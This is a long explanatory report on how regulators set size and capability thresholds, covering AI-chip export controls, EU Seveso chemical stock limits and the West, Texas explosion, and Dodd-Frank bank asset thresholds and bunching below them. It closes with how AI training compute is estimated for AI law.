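Here R is how many trillion 64-bit additions and multiplications a processor can perform each second, and W is a weight for its type. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which perform the same calculation on long rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. At the limit of 0.75, a vector machine could perform about 0.83 trillion operations per second and a non-vector machine 2.5 trillion. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the weights to roughly reflect how the two types performed on real applications. It thought vector machines mattered more for national security, and their MTOPS ratings had arguably been too low.

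The new formula also left out operations on short numbers. Cheap processors had become fast at these operations because they are useful for video and sound, and counting them could make a machine look up to twice as capable of scientific work as it was.

Clusters joined by local networks did not count. The bureau had set the limit with Chinese clusters in mind, some of which were among the 500 fastest computers. It stopped trying to control speeds that ordinary parts could reach. It expected only six fewer licence applications for fast computers over the next six months, a drop of about 90%, and expected the reduction to shrink as manufacturers brought out faster machines. Wassenaar members have since raised the limit, including at their meeting in December 2015.

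GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the case for the new limit, like the cases for earlier limits, did not fully meet the legal requirements.

### AI chips and the A800

AI made short numbers important again. Developers train most large models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and a chip that could only handle such numbers would score zero under the 2006 formula, however fast it was. In October 2022, the United States therefore introduced a separate control on AI chips for China. It measured what regulators now call total processing performance (TPP):

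TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which was above the limit of 4,800. Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter numbers. The A100 can perform 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992.

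The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached the computing speed threshold and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800, a similar version of its newer H100. Slower connections hamper training because a large model needs many chips working together. But buyers still got the full computing speed the rule was meant to restrict, so Nvidia avoided the licence requirement while removing only part of the hazard.

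The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test of chip-to-chip bandwidth and required a licence for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The A800 and H800 both exceeded that threshold. The rule also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needs the same licence if its density is 5.92 or more.

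The density test makes it harder to avoid the controls by splitting a chip into smaller ones. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.04. If Nvidia cut the design in half, each half would have a TPP of only 2,496 but the same density, so it would still need a licence. To get below the density limit, a manufacturer has to spread the same computing power over more silicon, which makes that computing power more expensive.

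### The limits in late 2026

The United States has since relaxed its controls on some chips well above the 2023 limit of 4,800. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to an analysis on the legal site JD Supra. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates the H200's TPP as 15,832, more than three times the 2023 limit.

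The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, made this policy a rule. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now review applications for China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip moves data to and from its memory. More of it allows developers to train larger models and use chips more efficiently, according to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, so officials do not have to rely on the manufacturer's specifications.

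The rule also limits a company's shipments of a product to China to half of what it ships to American customers for use in the United States. IAPS, a research institute, argues that shipments within this cap would still greatly improve China's capabilities. The cap rises with American sales, regardless of what China might do with the extra chips.

Another rule, in force since November 19, 2026, covers Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total (about 758 H200s) to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The total includes chips in linked data centres, which share work over a network, so clusters count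 towards this threshold, unlike under the 2006 formula.

A company can still split its computing, but it now has to separate whole data centres. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, advises operators with several sites to check whether the rule would count those sites together, and to consider whether to keep computing for Chinese customers separate. The total is also harder to verify than a chip's TPP. A laboratory can test a chip, but an outsider needs the operator's records to find out who is using it.

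The November rule relies on more than these numbers. It requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary also has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards (Wang, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, 2026).

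### How to change a limit

A threshold on a quantity that grows this quickly needs a rule for updating it, as does a threshold on training compute. The 1997 law specified what the President had to report before raising the limit, but not when to change the limit or by how much. Commerce also argued that the law required the department to use MTOPS, even after government and industry experts had agreed that the measure was obsolete.

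In 2000, GAO collected several ideas for changing the limit automatically. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, suggested that officials check every six months which American processors had entered mass production and set the limit at a multiple of one processor's speed. Critics doubted that the sales data would be reliable, and one official objected that the method had nothing to do with national security. Another idea was to require licences for any computer fast enough to join the public list of the world's 500 fastest. That list uses a benchmark anyone can inspect and comes out twice a year.

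Both ideas would have made increases more predictable, but neither measures the hazard. Designing a given warhead takes the same amount of calculation even when faster computers go on sale. Kumar and Manning's moving threshold for AI models has the same weakness. There is still a case for following the market, since a licence achieves little if the buyer can get the same speed elsewhere. Officials then have to confirm that the buyer can, and in 2002 they mostly accepted the industry's claims without checking them.

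Companies will always have a reason to lobby over such changes, because a higher limit lets them sell more products without a licence. They also know more than officials about which chips will soon be in production, so a regulator can't ignore them. The choice of formula can also favour some companies. In 2002, the State Department cited industry experts who warned that a measure similar to the one adopted in 2006 would favour some manufacturers' designs. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied countries, the government gave up enforcing a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The November 2026 rule is open for comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the 12,000,000 threshold and on how the rule adds data centres together.

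## Chemical stocks and the problem of the list

Buyers in the 1990s could get around American limits on fast computers by linking several slower ones. European law on chemical accidents makes a similar trick harder by requiring operators to add up the dangerous substances on a site, each as a fraction of its own limit. But the method works only for substances that officials have recognised as dangerous and given a sensible limit. Ammonium nitrate was on neither of American regulators' two main accident-prevention lists when a stock of it exploded in West, Texas, in 2013.

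### Two tiers and a sum

The European Union's rules are in *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III after the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. An annex gives two quantities for most of the dangerous substances it lists. A site is in the lower tier if it holds at least the smaller quantity, and in the upper tier if it holds at least the larger. Operators have to count the most they have or are likely to have at any one time, so emptying tanks before an inspection doesn't change a site's tier.

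Some of the quantities apply to whole classes of hazard, such as flammable gases. Others apply to 48 named entries and override the figure for the class.

| Substance or class | Lower tier from (tonnes) | Upper tier from (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Most acutely toxic substances (class) | 5 | 20 |
| Flammable gases (class) | 10 | 50 |
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Ammonia | 50 | 200 |
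| Liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) | 50 | 200 |
| Petrol, diesel and similar fuels | 2,500 | 25,000 |

Lower-tier operators must tell the authorities what they hold and write a policy for preventing major accidents. Upper-tier operators must also prepare emergency plans and a safety report, which describes possible accidents, how likely they are and which areas they could affect.

If no single stock reaches its limit, the operator adds them all up as fractions:

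q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + …

Here q is the amount of each substance and Q is its limit for a given tier. The site belongs in that tier if the sum is 1 or more. For a site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia, the sum is 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1, so the site is in the lower tier, although neither stock would put it there alone. With the upper-tier limits, the sum is 6/25 + 25/200 = 0.365, which is well below 1, so the site is not in the upper tier.

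The limits determine how much of one substance counts as equivalent to another. A tonne of chlorine counts as much as five tonnes of ammonia in the lower-tier sum and eight tonnes in the upper-tier sum. The relative danger of the two gases doesn't change with the tier, so at least one of these ratios must be partly a matter of convention.

The directive also limits which hazards operators can add together. They work out one sum for dangers to health, another for fire and explosion, and a third for the environment. Suppose a site has 180 kilograms of phosgene, a poisonous gas, and 30 tonnes of LPG. Each is at 0.6 of its limit, but the operator doesn't add them together, so the site stays outside the rules even though an LPG fire could burst the phosgene tank. The 1996 version of the directive, Seveso II, grouped hazards differently, with poisons and environmental hazards in the same sum.

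*FAQs by Regulation*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, says that a site with stocks below the threshold may still be covered by the rules if dangerous substances could form when a process gets out of control.

### How officials chose the limits

The first Seveso directive relied mainly on a list of 180 named substances. Wood (2009) explains in *The Seveso II experience in the application of generic substance criteria* that such a list is very clear, but keeping it complete is scientifically hard and politically contentious. Seveso II therefore relied mostly on classes of substances, which cover a new poison once it is classified as toxic. Operators also had to provisionally classify any unclassified substance that could cause an equally serious accident. Wood still calls the thresholds for whole classes "highly imperfect proxies for hazard potential".

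National authorities negotiated the quantities, according to the Government of Canada's *Rationale for list of regulated substances under Canadian Environmental Protection Act*. Smeder's *Substances covered by Part 1, Annex I, of the Seveso II Directive*, a report for the European Commission's research centre, gives some of the reasoning. Based on toxicity alone, chlorine would have had limits of 50 and 200 tonnes. Officials chose 10 and 25 because chlorine is widely used and was involved in 11% of the accidents in the Commission's database up to 1993. Bromine has a worse toxicity rating than chlorine but got higher limits because the experts thought it less likely to cause a major accident. They raised arsenic pentoxide's existing limit of half a tonne because it would have covered too many sites. Smeder also points out that a stock below the threshold may still cause a major accident.

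The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to calculate its limits instead. The Government of Canada, which adopted the method, calls the principle "equivalence of harm," meaning that a threshold amount of any listed substance should be able to do about the same damage.

For explosives, EPA asked how much would produce a blast of 3 pounds per square inch at 100 metres, enough to wreck buildings and throw people to the ground. It used a standard scaling law:

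D = K × W<sup>1/3</sup>

D is the distance at which the blast has a given pressure, W is the weight of explosive in TNT equivalent, and K is a constant for that pressure. Because D grows with the cube root of W, doubling the distance takes eight times as much explosive. EPA arrived at 5,000 pounds for explosives. It chose 10,000 pounds for flammable substances because a vapour cloud of that weight could also kill people 100 metres away if it detonated.

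EPA used a different scale for poisons. It took the highest concentration in air that a person could escape from within 30 minutes without lasting harm, divided it by an index of how easily the substance gets into the air, and sorted the results into bands with thresholds from 500 to 20,000 pounds. Chlorine is a gas, so its index is 1, and its concentration of about 0.07 milligrams per litre puts it in the 2,500-pound band. EPA had considered modelling how a poisonous cloud spreads, but changing the assumed weather and terrain changed the result about a hundredfold.

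### Enschede and Toulouse

Two accidents soon exposed weaknesses in Seveso II. In May 2000, a fireworks depot exploded in Enschede, the Netherlands, killing about 20 people. In September 2001, ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser plant in Toulouse, France, killing about 30. *Directive 2003/105/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) changed the rules in response to both.

After Enschede, the EU aligned its definition of explosives with the international transport classes. The 1996 directive had put fireworks in a class with limits of 50 and 200 tonnes. In Wood's table of examples, most display fireworks fall in the stricter class, with limits of 10 and 50 tonnes.

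Ammonium nitrate was harder to deal with because its danger depends on its condition. The pure substance is difficult to detonate, but contamination with fuel, metal powder or sugar can make it sensitive to heat or shock. Smeder reports that its chemical properties would probably have given it limits of 50 and 200 tonnes, but Seveso II had carried over much higher limits from the older directive. The 2003 amendment created four entries for ammonium nitrate, and Seveso III keeps them.

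| Ammonium nitrate | Lower tier from (tonnes) | Upper tier from (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed fertilisers that keep decomposing once they start | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Fertiliser grade | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Technical grade | 350 | 2,500 |
| Factory rejects, returned material, and fertiliser that fails a detonation test | 10 | 50 |

The EU added the last entry in response to Toulouse. A tonne of rejected fertiliser now counts as much as 125 tonnes of good fertiliser, so an inspector needs to know the fertiliser's quality as well as its weight. But the rules do not apply to farms and other end users who temporarily hold fertiliser that has gone bad and is waiting for removal.

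### The explosion in West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company set off an explosion that killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. The company had 80,000 to 120,000 pounds (36 to 54 tonnes) of ammonium nitrate in a building with wooden bins. Four school buildings, a nursing home, an apartment complex and a playground were nearby. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates accidents but doesn't make rules. Its report, *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), examines why regulators had missed the danger.

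The United States had two main sets of rules for preventing chemical accidents, EPA's to protect the public and those of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to protect workers. Both listed substances and set a threshold for each, but neither list included fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate.

OSHA meant to list reactive chemicals with a danger rating of 3 or 4, but it left out ammonium nitrate, which had a rating of 3. The agency considered adding it in the late 1990s, but CSB found that OSHA shelved the idea in 2001.

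EPA had considered reactive substances when it drew up its list in the early 1990s, but put them off because it had no adequate technical basis for estimating how they could harm people outside a site. It listed high explosives, but removed them in 1998 to settle a legal challenge from their manufacturers. In 2002, CSB identified 167 past accidents with reactive chemicals and urged both agencies to extend their rules. Neither had done so by the time of the explosion.

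The company also stored 34,000 pounds of ammonia, which was on both lists with a threshold of 10,000 pounds. EPA therefore required an accident plan, and the company's 2011 plan covered toxic leaks, equipment failure and earthquakes but not fire or explosion. OSHA's rules didn't apply even to the ammonia, because OSHA exempted businesses that made more than half of their income from sales to end users, in this case farmers.

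Listing ammonium nitrate would not have been enough by itself. The Department of Homeland Security did list it, under rules meant to prevent terrorism, and the company had about 60 times the reporting threshold of 2,000 pounds. But the company never reported its stock, so the department didn't know about it until it exploded. OSHA also had a standard for storing ammonium nitrate, but it allowed wooden bins if the operator protected the wood from absorbing the chemical.

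The European rules probably would not have covered the site either, although they name ammonium nitrate. Fifty-four tonnes is about 4% of the lower-tier limit for fertiliser grade. The site also held about 15 tonnes of ammonia, against a limit of 50, but the two fractions add up to only 0.35, below the threshold of 1. If the fertiliser had failed the detonation test, the same 54 tonnes would have put the company in the upper tier.

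### What has changed since

CSB recommended that both agencies add ammonium nitrate to their lists. According to Feedstuffs, the Agricultural Retailers Association objected that EPA's programme comes from the Clean Air Act and deals with releases into the air, whereas this fertiliser is a dry solid. CSB argued that EPA must have counted a blast as a release, because it had based its old threshold for explosives on blast waves.

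EPA left ammonium nitrate out of its January 2017 amendments and told CSB that it planned no immediate action. In February 2023, EPA said it intended to evaluate the substance in a future rule, according to CSB (2023). OSHA tried in 2015 to narrow its exemption for retailers, which would have brought more than 3,800 sites with ammonia under its rules, but a federal appeals court threw out the change the following year. The Texas Tribune (2016) reported that CSB judged the Texas legislature's response "not entirely adequate".

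EPA expanded its accident-prevention rules in 2024, then proposed in February 2026 to cancel or scale back many of the additions. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane's summary, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), still described the changes as a proposal.

### Stocks just under the limit

Operators have an obvious reason to stay below a threshold, but the evidence that they do so is mostly anecdotal. The trade article *Are you close?* (EHS Daily Advisor) advises American operators near a threshold to keep records proving that they stayed under it, which may spare them from preparing an accident plan. This shows that the practice exists, but not how common it is. The evidence of careless counting is better. EPA (2021) reported that inspectors frequently found warehouses that had failed to count every container, or whose inventory systems had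 failed to detect that stocks were over the threshold.

Holding less of a chemical reduces the harm one accident at the site could do, just as a lighter drone hits less hard. But if the factory uses as much as before, it needs more deliveries, and some of the hazard moves to roads and railways. Bromine, for example, came in tanks of about 15 tonnes when Smeder wrote. A factory that held only one tank at a time would stay under the lower-tier limit of 20 tonnes, however many tanks it used in a year.

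Stored chemicals can also count as being in transit. EPA's programme exempts "storage incident to transportation", and Emerson, Rice and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, note that the 2026 proposal leaves the exemption's scope unclear.

A company can also stay under a limit by moving part of its stock to another site. The European limits apply to each establishment separately, so two neighbouring companies could each hold 9 tonnes of chlorine without either reaching 10. The directive deals with this only partly, by requiring an upper-tier operator's safety report to identify neighbouring sites that could cause an accident or make one worse, including sites the directive does not cover. EPA treats several tanks as a single process if the same accident could involve them, but it leaves that judgment to the operator, who should be able to document it.

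### A common scale for AI

Regulators can count chlorine and ammonia toward a single total because officials have decided how much of each counts as one unit. Nobody has set comparable rates for an AI model's dangerous abilities, let alone for proxies as different as training compute and number of users. Adding test scores also makes less sense than adding tonnes. Two half-full tanks hold as much chlorine as one full tank, but a model that scores halfway to the limit on both a hacking test and a biology test may be unable to complete either kind of attack.

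A regulator who lists only the dangers that are easy to measure could also repeat EPA's mistake with reactive chemicals. EPA had scales for poisons, fires and explosives, and left out substances that didn't fit them. An AI law could borrow the European rule on unclassified substances and require developers to treat an unlisted ability like a listed one that could do similar harm. That would still depend on the developer recognising the danger, and the company in West wrote an accident plan that didn't mention fire.

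## Bank size and the firms that stay just below the line

Bunching is much easier to study among American banks than among chemical sites, because banks report their total assets every quarter and researchers can count how many are on each side of a threshold.

### Why lawmakers chose total assets

A bank's assets are what it owns and what others owe it, mostly loans, bonds and cash. Congress used the total value of these assets in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis, to decide which banks would face stricter supervision, with thresholds at $10 billion and $50 billion.

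Regulators commonly sort banks by assets because a larger bank's failure generally does more damage to the rest of the economy, according to the Kansas City Fed's *How Should Bank Supervision and Regulation Be Tailored?* Asset thresholds are also simple, and the Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* calls them objective and transparent, but it warns that relying on a single number can create a "cliff", where a bank's duties suddenly jump.

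The same service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017) points out that each bank is only slightly larger than the next, and that banks differ in many other ways. This makes it hard to say objectively at what size a bank's failure would endanger the financial system. In 2018, Congress raised the upper threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, apply stricter rules from $100 billion. Regulators then made the rules tighten in several smaller steps, which took effect in 2020.

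*Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) describes the duties under the 2010 law, and the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (2026) the later duties.

| Threshold | Main duties that began there |
|---|---|
| $10 billion (2010 law) | Oversight by a new consumer protection agency, a cap on debit-card fees, yearly stress tests |
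| $50 billion (2010 law, since replaced) | Stricter capital and liquidity rules, more stress tests, yearly plans for winding up the bank |
| $100 billion (since 2020) | Stress tests by the Fed every two years, liquidity rules |
| $250 billion (since 2020) | Stress tests by the Fed every year, tighter liquidity rules, an extra limit on borrowing |
| $700 billion (since 2020) | Yearly stress tests by the bank too, still tighter liquidity rules, and bonds available for sale count at market value in the bank's capital |

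Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, and liquidity is the bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money back. A stress test estimates how the bank would fare in an imagined recession.

### Bunching below $10 billion

*Fear of $10 Billion* (Liberty Street Economics, 2016), a study by New York Fed researchers, covers banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets in roughly the five years before and after the 2010 law. Of the banks' quarterly asset figures, 48% were below $10 billion before the law and 77% were after it. The study found no such shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion. Banks just below the $10 billion line moved above it for the next four quarters in 25 of 167 cases (15%) before the law and in 16 of 217 (7%) after it.

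Later work agrees. Dhasmana (2026), in *Regulatory Thresholds and the Supply of Small Business Credit*, found no sign of a break in the distribution of bank sizes at $10 billion in 2006–2009 (p = 0.7), but a clear one in 2012–2019 (p = 0.0002). Alvero and colleagues, using about 40,000 quarterly figures from 2001 to 2019, found bunching below both $10 billion and $50 billion but none at $20 billion or $40 billion, so banks were avoiding the rules rather than just favoring round numbers.

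Alvero and colleagues also used the bunching to estimate what the rules cost. They treated the rules as a tax on profits that begins at the threshold. A bank that would naturally be slightly larger can shrink to avoid the tax, but loses some business by doing so. For the bank that is indifferent between the two choices:

cost of the rules, as a share of profits = 1 − (1 + d)e<sup>−d</sup>

Here d is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bank's preferred size to the threshold. The estimated burden at the $10 billion threshold was 0.41% of profits, which gives a d of about 0.093 and a preferred size of about $11 billion. Such a bank gives up about 9% of its assets to save 0.41% of its profits, which is worthwhile because a bank near its most profitable size loses very little by being a bit smaller. For small d, this loss is roughly d²/2 as a share of profits, so quadrupling the burden at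 $10 billion would roughly double d, and banks that would otherwise reach about $12 billion would stay below the line.

The rules that began at $50 billion cost a further 0.11% of profits. For a bank of that size, the two sets of rules together cost about $4.2 million a year, much less than banks had claimed in surveys. But the estimate may be too low. For a bank at $10 billion with average profits, the estimated cost is only about $660,000 a year, even though the cap on debit-card fees cut the average fee by about half. Banks that can't control their size precisely will bunch below the line less than the model predicts, which leads it to underestimate the cost of the rules.

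Most banks near the $10 billion threshold only delay crossing it. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) found that banks approaching $10 billion in assets slowed their growth by taking in deposits more slowly, then crossed the threshold by buying another bank. Of 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. A bank can't avoid the threshold by splitting into smaller banks under the same owner, because the rules count the whole group's assets.

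Liberty Street Economics suggests that rules that discourage size could be useful where size itself is dangerous, but notes that $10 billion banks are not considered important to the whole financial system. Shrinking a bank from $10.5 billion to $9.9 billion is therefore mostly gaming the rules. Mergers that take banks over the line may even increase the risk, since Ballew and colleagues found that banks crossing it this way bought larger and riskier targets.

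It is less clear whether the threshold raises borrowers' costs. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the lines made loans more slowly and charged more for commercial loans. Ballew and colleagues used two other measures and found no such change in interest rates. Dhasmana found that rates on government-backed loans to small businesses rose instead at banks above the $10 billion line, by 0.5 to 0.86 percentage points relative to banks below it. Dhasmana says the rise was concentrated among banks that lend heavily to businesses, but the paper's table shows a larger effect among banks that lend less to them, so the paper's explanation is doubtful.

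### Smaller jumps at higher lines

The 2019 reform replaced one large jump in duties with several smaller ones, so it helps show how much the size of the jump matters. The Cleveland Fed study compared bank sizes from 2016 to 2023. Before the reform, about 75% of the recorded sizes between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. After the $50 billion threshold was removed, banks bunched less just below it, and about twice as many grew past it.

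Banks began to bunch just below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion. The study links the difference to the duties that apply at each line. At $100 billion, a bank first faces Fed stress tests and liquidity rules, while at $250 billion most of the changes tighten existing duties. This fits the idea that a bigger jump in duties gives firms a stronger reason to stay below a line. Few banks are that large, however, and after the reform only five crossed $100 billion and four crossed $250 billion.

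Banks were still bunched near the size thresholds in early 2025, when five regional banks were within $50 billion of the $250 billion threshold and six more were just below $100 billion, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).

### Silicon Valley Bank

On March 10, 2023, California's financial regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. That was more than four times the original upper threshold, but under the new thresholds SVB was in the $100 billion to $250 billion group, which had lighter rules.

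SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits also exceeded the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money as soon as they doubted the bank.

In its own review, published that April, the Fed blamed SVB's managers, Fed supervisors and the lighter rules. It concluded that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, from the think tank American Action Forum, accepted the criticism of managers and supervisors but blamed inflation and the Fed's interest-rate increases instead of the 2018 reform.

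Both sides have a point, because size and interest-rate risk belong to different parts of the risk formula. A bank's assets partly indicate how much damage its failure could do, but they are a poor guide to how likely it is to fail. Two days after SVB closed, the government invoked an exception for systemic risk to protect all of its depositors, including those with deposits above the insurance limit. Regulators therefore treated the failure of a $209 billion bank as a danger to the whole system, which is a strong argument that the $250 billion threshold for the full rules was too high.

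A lower size threshold would still not have measured SVB's bonds or deposits. The rule that makes banks count market losses on some of their bonds begins only at $700 billion in assets. Even if it had applied to SVB, it would have captured only part of the losses, because the bank held most of its bonds in an accounting class the rule doesn't cover. Regulators needed size to choose which banks to watch closely, and other measures to detect problems inside them.

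### The Basel score

Regulators already use a composite measure for the largest international banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, scores each bank in five categories, each weighted 20%: size, links to other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border activity. The Congressional Research Service counted 12 indicators across these categories in 2017, and the committee has since added trading volume.

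For each indicator, the committee divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample of large banks and multiplies by 10,000. The bank's score is the weighted average of these results. If a bank accounts for 3% of the total in two categories and 2% in the other three, its score is (300 + 300 + 200 + 200 + 200) / 5 = 240. The score determines how much extra capital the bank must hold, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets.

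| Score | Extra capital |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

If a bank had the same share in every category and reduced its size by 10%, and nothing else, its score would fall by only about 2%. That makes the score harder to game than total assets. But the capital requirements in the table still jump at certain scores. A bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets must hold another $5 billion of capital if its score rises from 229 to 230.

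The score is also hard to understand and predict. Banks are scored relative to each other, so the Basel Committee notes that a correction to one bank's figures changes every bank's score. If every bank in the sample doubled all of its activities, no score would change. The committee also caps the category for services that are hard to replace, which spares JP Morgan and Citi higher requirements, according to *Substitutability cap spares JPM, Citi higher Basel G-Sib surcharges*. Understanding why a bank is in a certain band requires knowing all of this, whereas anyone can compare a bank's total assets with $10 billion.

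### Shrinking for one day

The committee calculates the scores from financial year-end figures, so a bank can cut an indicator in December and restore it in January. Many do this with over-the-counter derivatives, contracts that two parties arrange directly, often to bet on or protect against price changes. This is gaming in the strict sense, because the hazard returns within weeks. The scoring system causes about half of banks' year-end reductions in these contracts, which amounts to some €30 trillion in face value, around 5% of the world total.

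Averaging a bank's score over the year removes most of the benefit of lowering it at year-end. Suppose the score would be 250 on every day except the last, when the bank gets it down to 228. With year-end figures, the bank needs 1% extra capital. With a daily average, its score is about 249.9, so it needs 1.5%. The bank can still lower the average, but only by doing less of the activity that raises its score for much of the year, which also reduces the hazard.

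According to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*, the Basel Committee consulted banks on averaging month-end, quarter-end or daily figures, and preferred daily ones. Month-end averages would still leave banks 12 dates a year on which to shrink their balance sheets. Daily reporting costs more, and the change has been slow. The committee's 2025 assessment still used year-end data.

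In 2023 the Fed proposed averaging its own version of the score and using steps of a tenth of a percentage point instead of half a point. Smaller steps would give banks less reason to stay just below any one of them. The Fed now expects to finish a revised version of these rules soon, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

### Inflation and the next thresholds

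A fixed dollar threshold becomes stricter as prices rise, because a bank can cross it without growing in real terms. Marsh and Jacobs, at the Kansas City Fed, found that inflation has played a greater part in banks' asset growth since the pandemic, whereas mergers mattered most before it. A revenue threshold for AI developers would also become stricter with inflation.

Some size thresholds in banking already move automatically. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, which covers lending to local communities, a "small bank" in 2026 is one with less than $1.649 billion in assets, a figure that regulators adjust for inflation, according to PolicyRisk's *Banks Get New Size Labels Under Inflation-Boosted CRA Thresholds* (2026). Another rule bars financial companies from growing through mergers beyond about a tenth of the whole financial sector's liabilities. That limit is currently $2.38 trillion,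 according to PolicyRisk's *New Cap Bars Banks From Topping $2.38 Trillion*.

In June 2026, bank associations asked the Fed to raise the large-bank thresholds to account for growth and inflation since 2019, and then to index them (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). A House bill would tie thresholds to nominal GDP, the size of the economy in current dollars (Congress.wiki, *TIER Act of 2025*). In September, Senator Katie Britt was preparing an indexing bill in the Senate (Williams, 2026, *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*). On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, testified that the Fed was developing a proposal to update the dollar thresholds in its own rules every five years. She said some had not changed in four decades, EconoTimes reported.

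Indexing the threshold to inflation keeps its real size constant. GDP usually grows faster than prices, so indexing to GDP also lets banks grow with the economy before stricter rules apply. That makes sense if the danger depends on a bank's share of the economy, but less sense if it depends on how many depositors could lose their money.

Some proposed increases are much larger than any index would produce. In December 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed raising the threshold for its risk-management standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. PolicyRisk (2025) reports that this would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to 8. The office set the $50 billion threshold in 2014, and adjusting it for inflation since then would raise it to only about $70 billion.

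## Training compute in AI law

Laws usually define the most advanced AI models by their training compute, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. The measure appeals to lawmakers partly because a developer can calculate it before training starts. Banks report their total assets every quarter, but AI developers file no comparable accounts of training compute, and many no longer publish the figure.

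### How to count the operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in the training data, the computer performs about six operations per parameter (another name for a weight). Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, apply the parameter to the token. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

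training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

DeepSeek-V3, released that December, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Only these active parameters count. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

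6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

Training operations can also be counted from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so anyone using this method must also estimate how fully the developer used them.

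The two methods can check each other. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by that time gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly a third of the chip's rated speed on 16-bit numbers. That rate is normal for a large training run, so the published figures are consistent. An inspector with a data centre's records could make the same comparison.

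### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After the main run, called pre-training, developers train the model further. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. Developers use this method to teach models to reason through long problems. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

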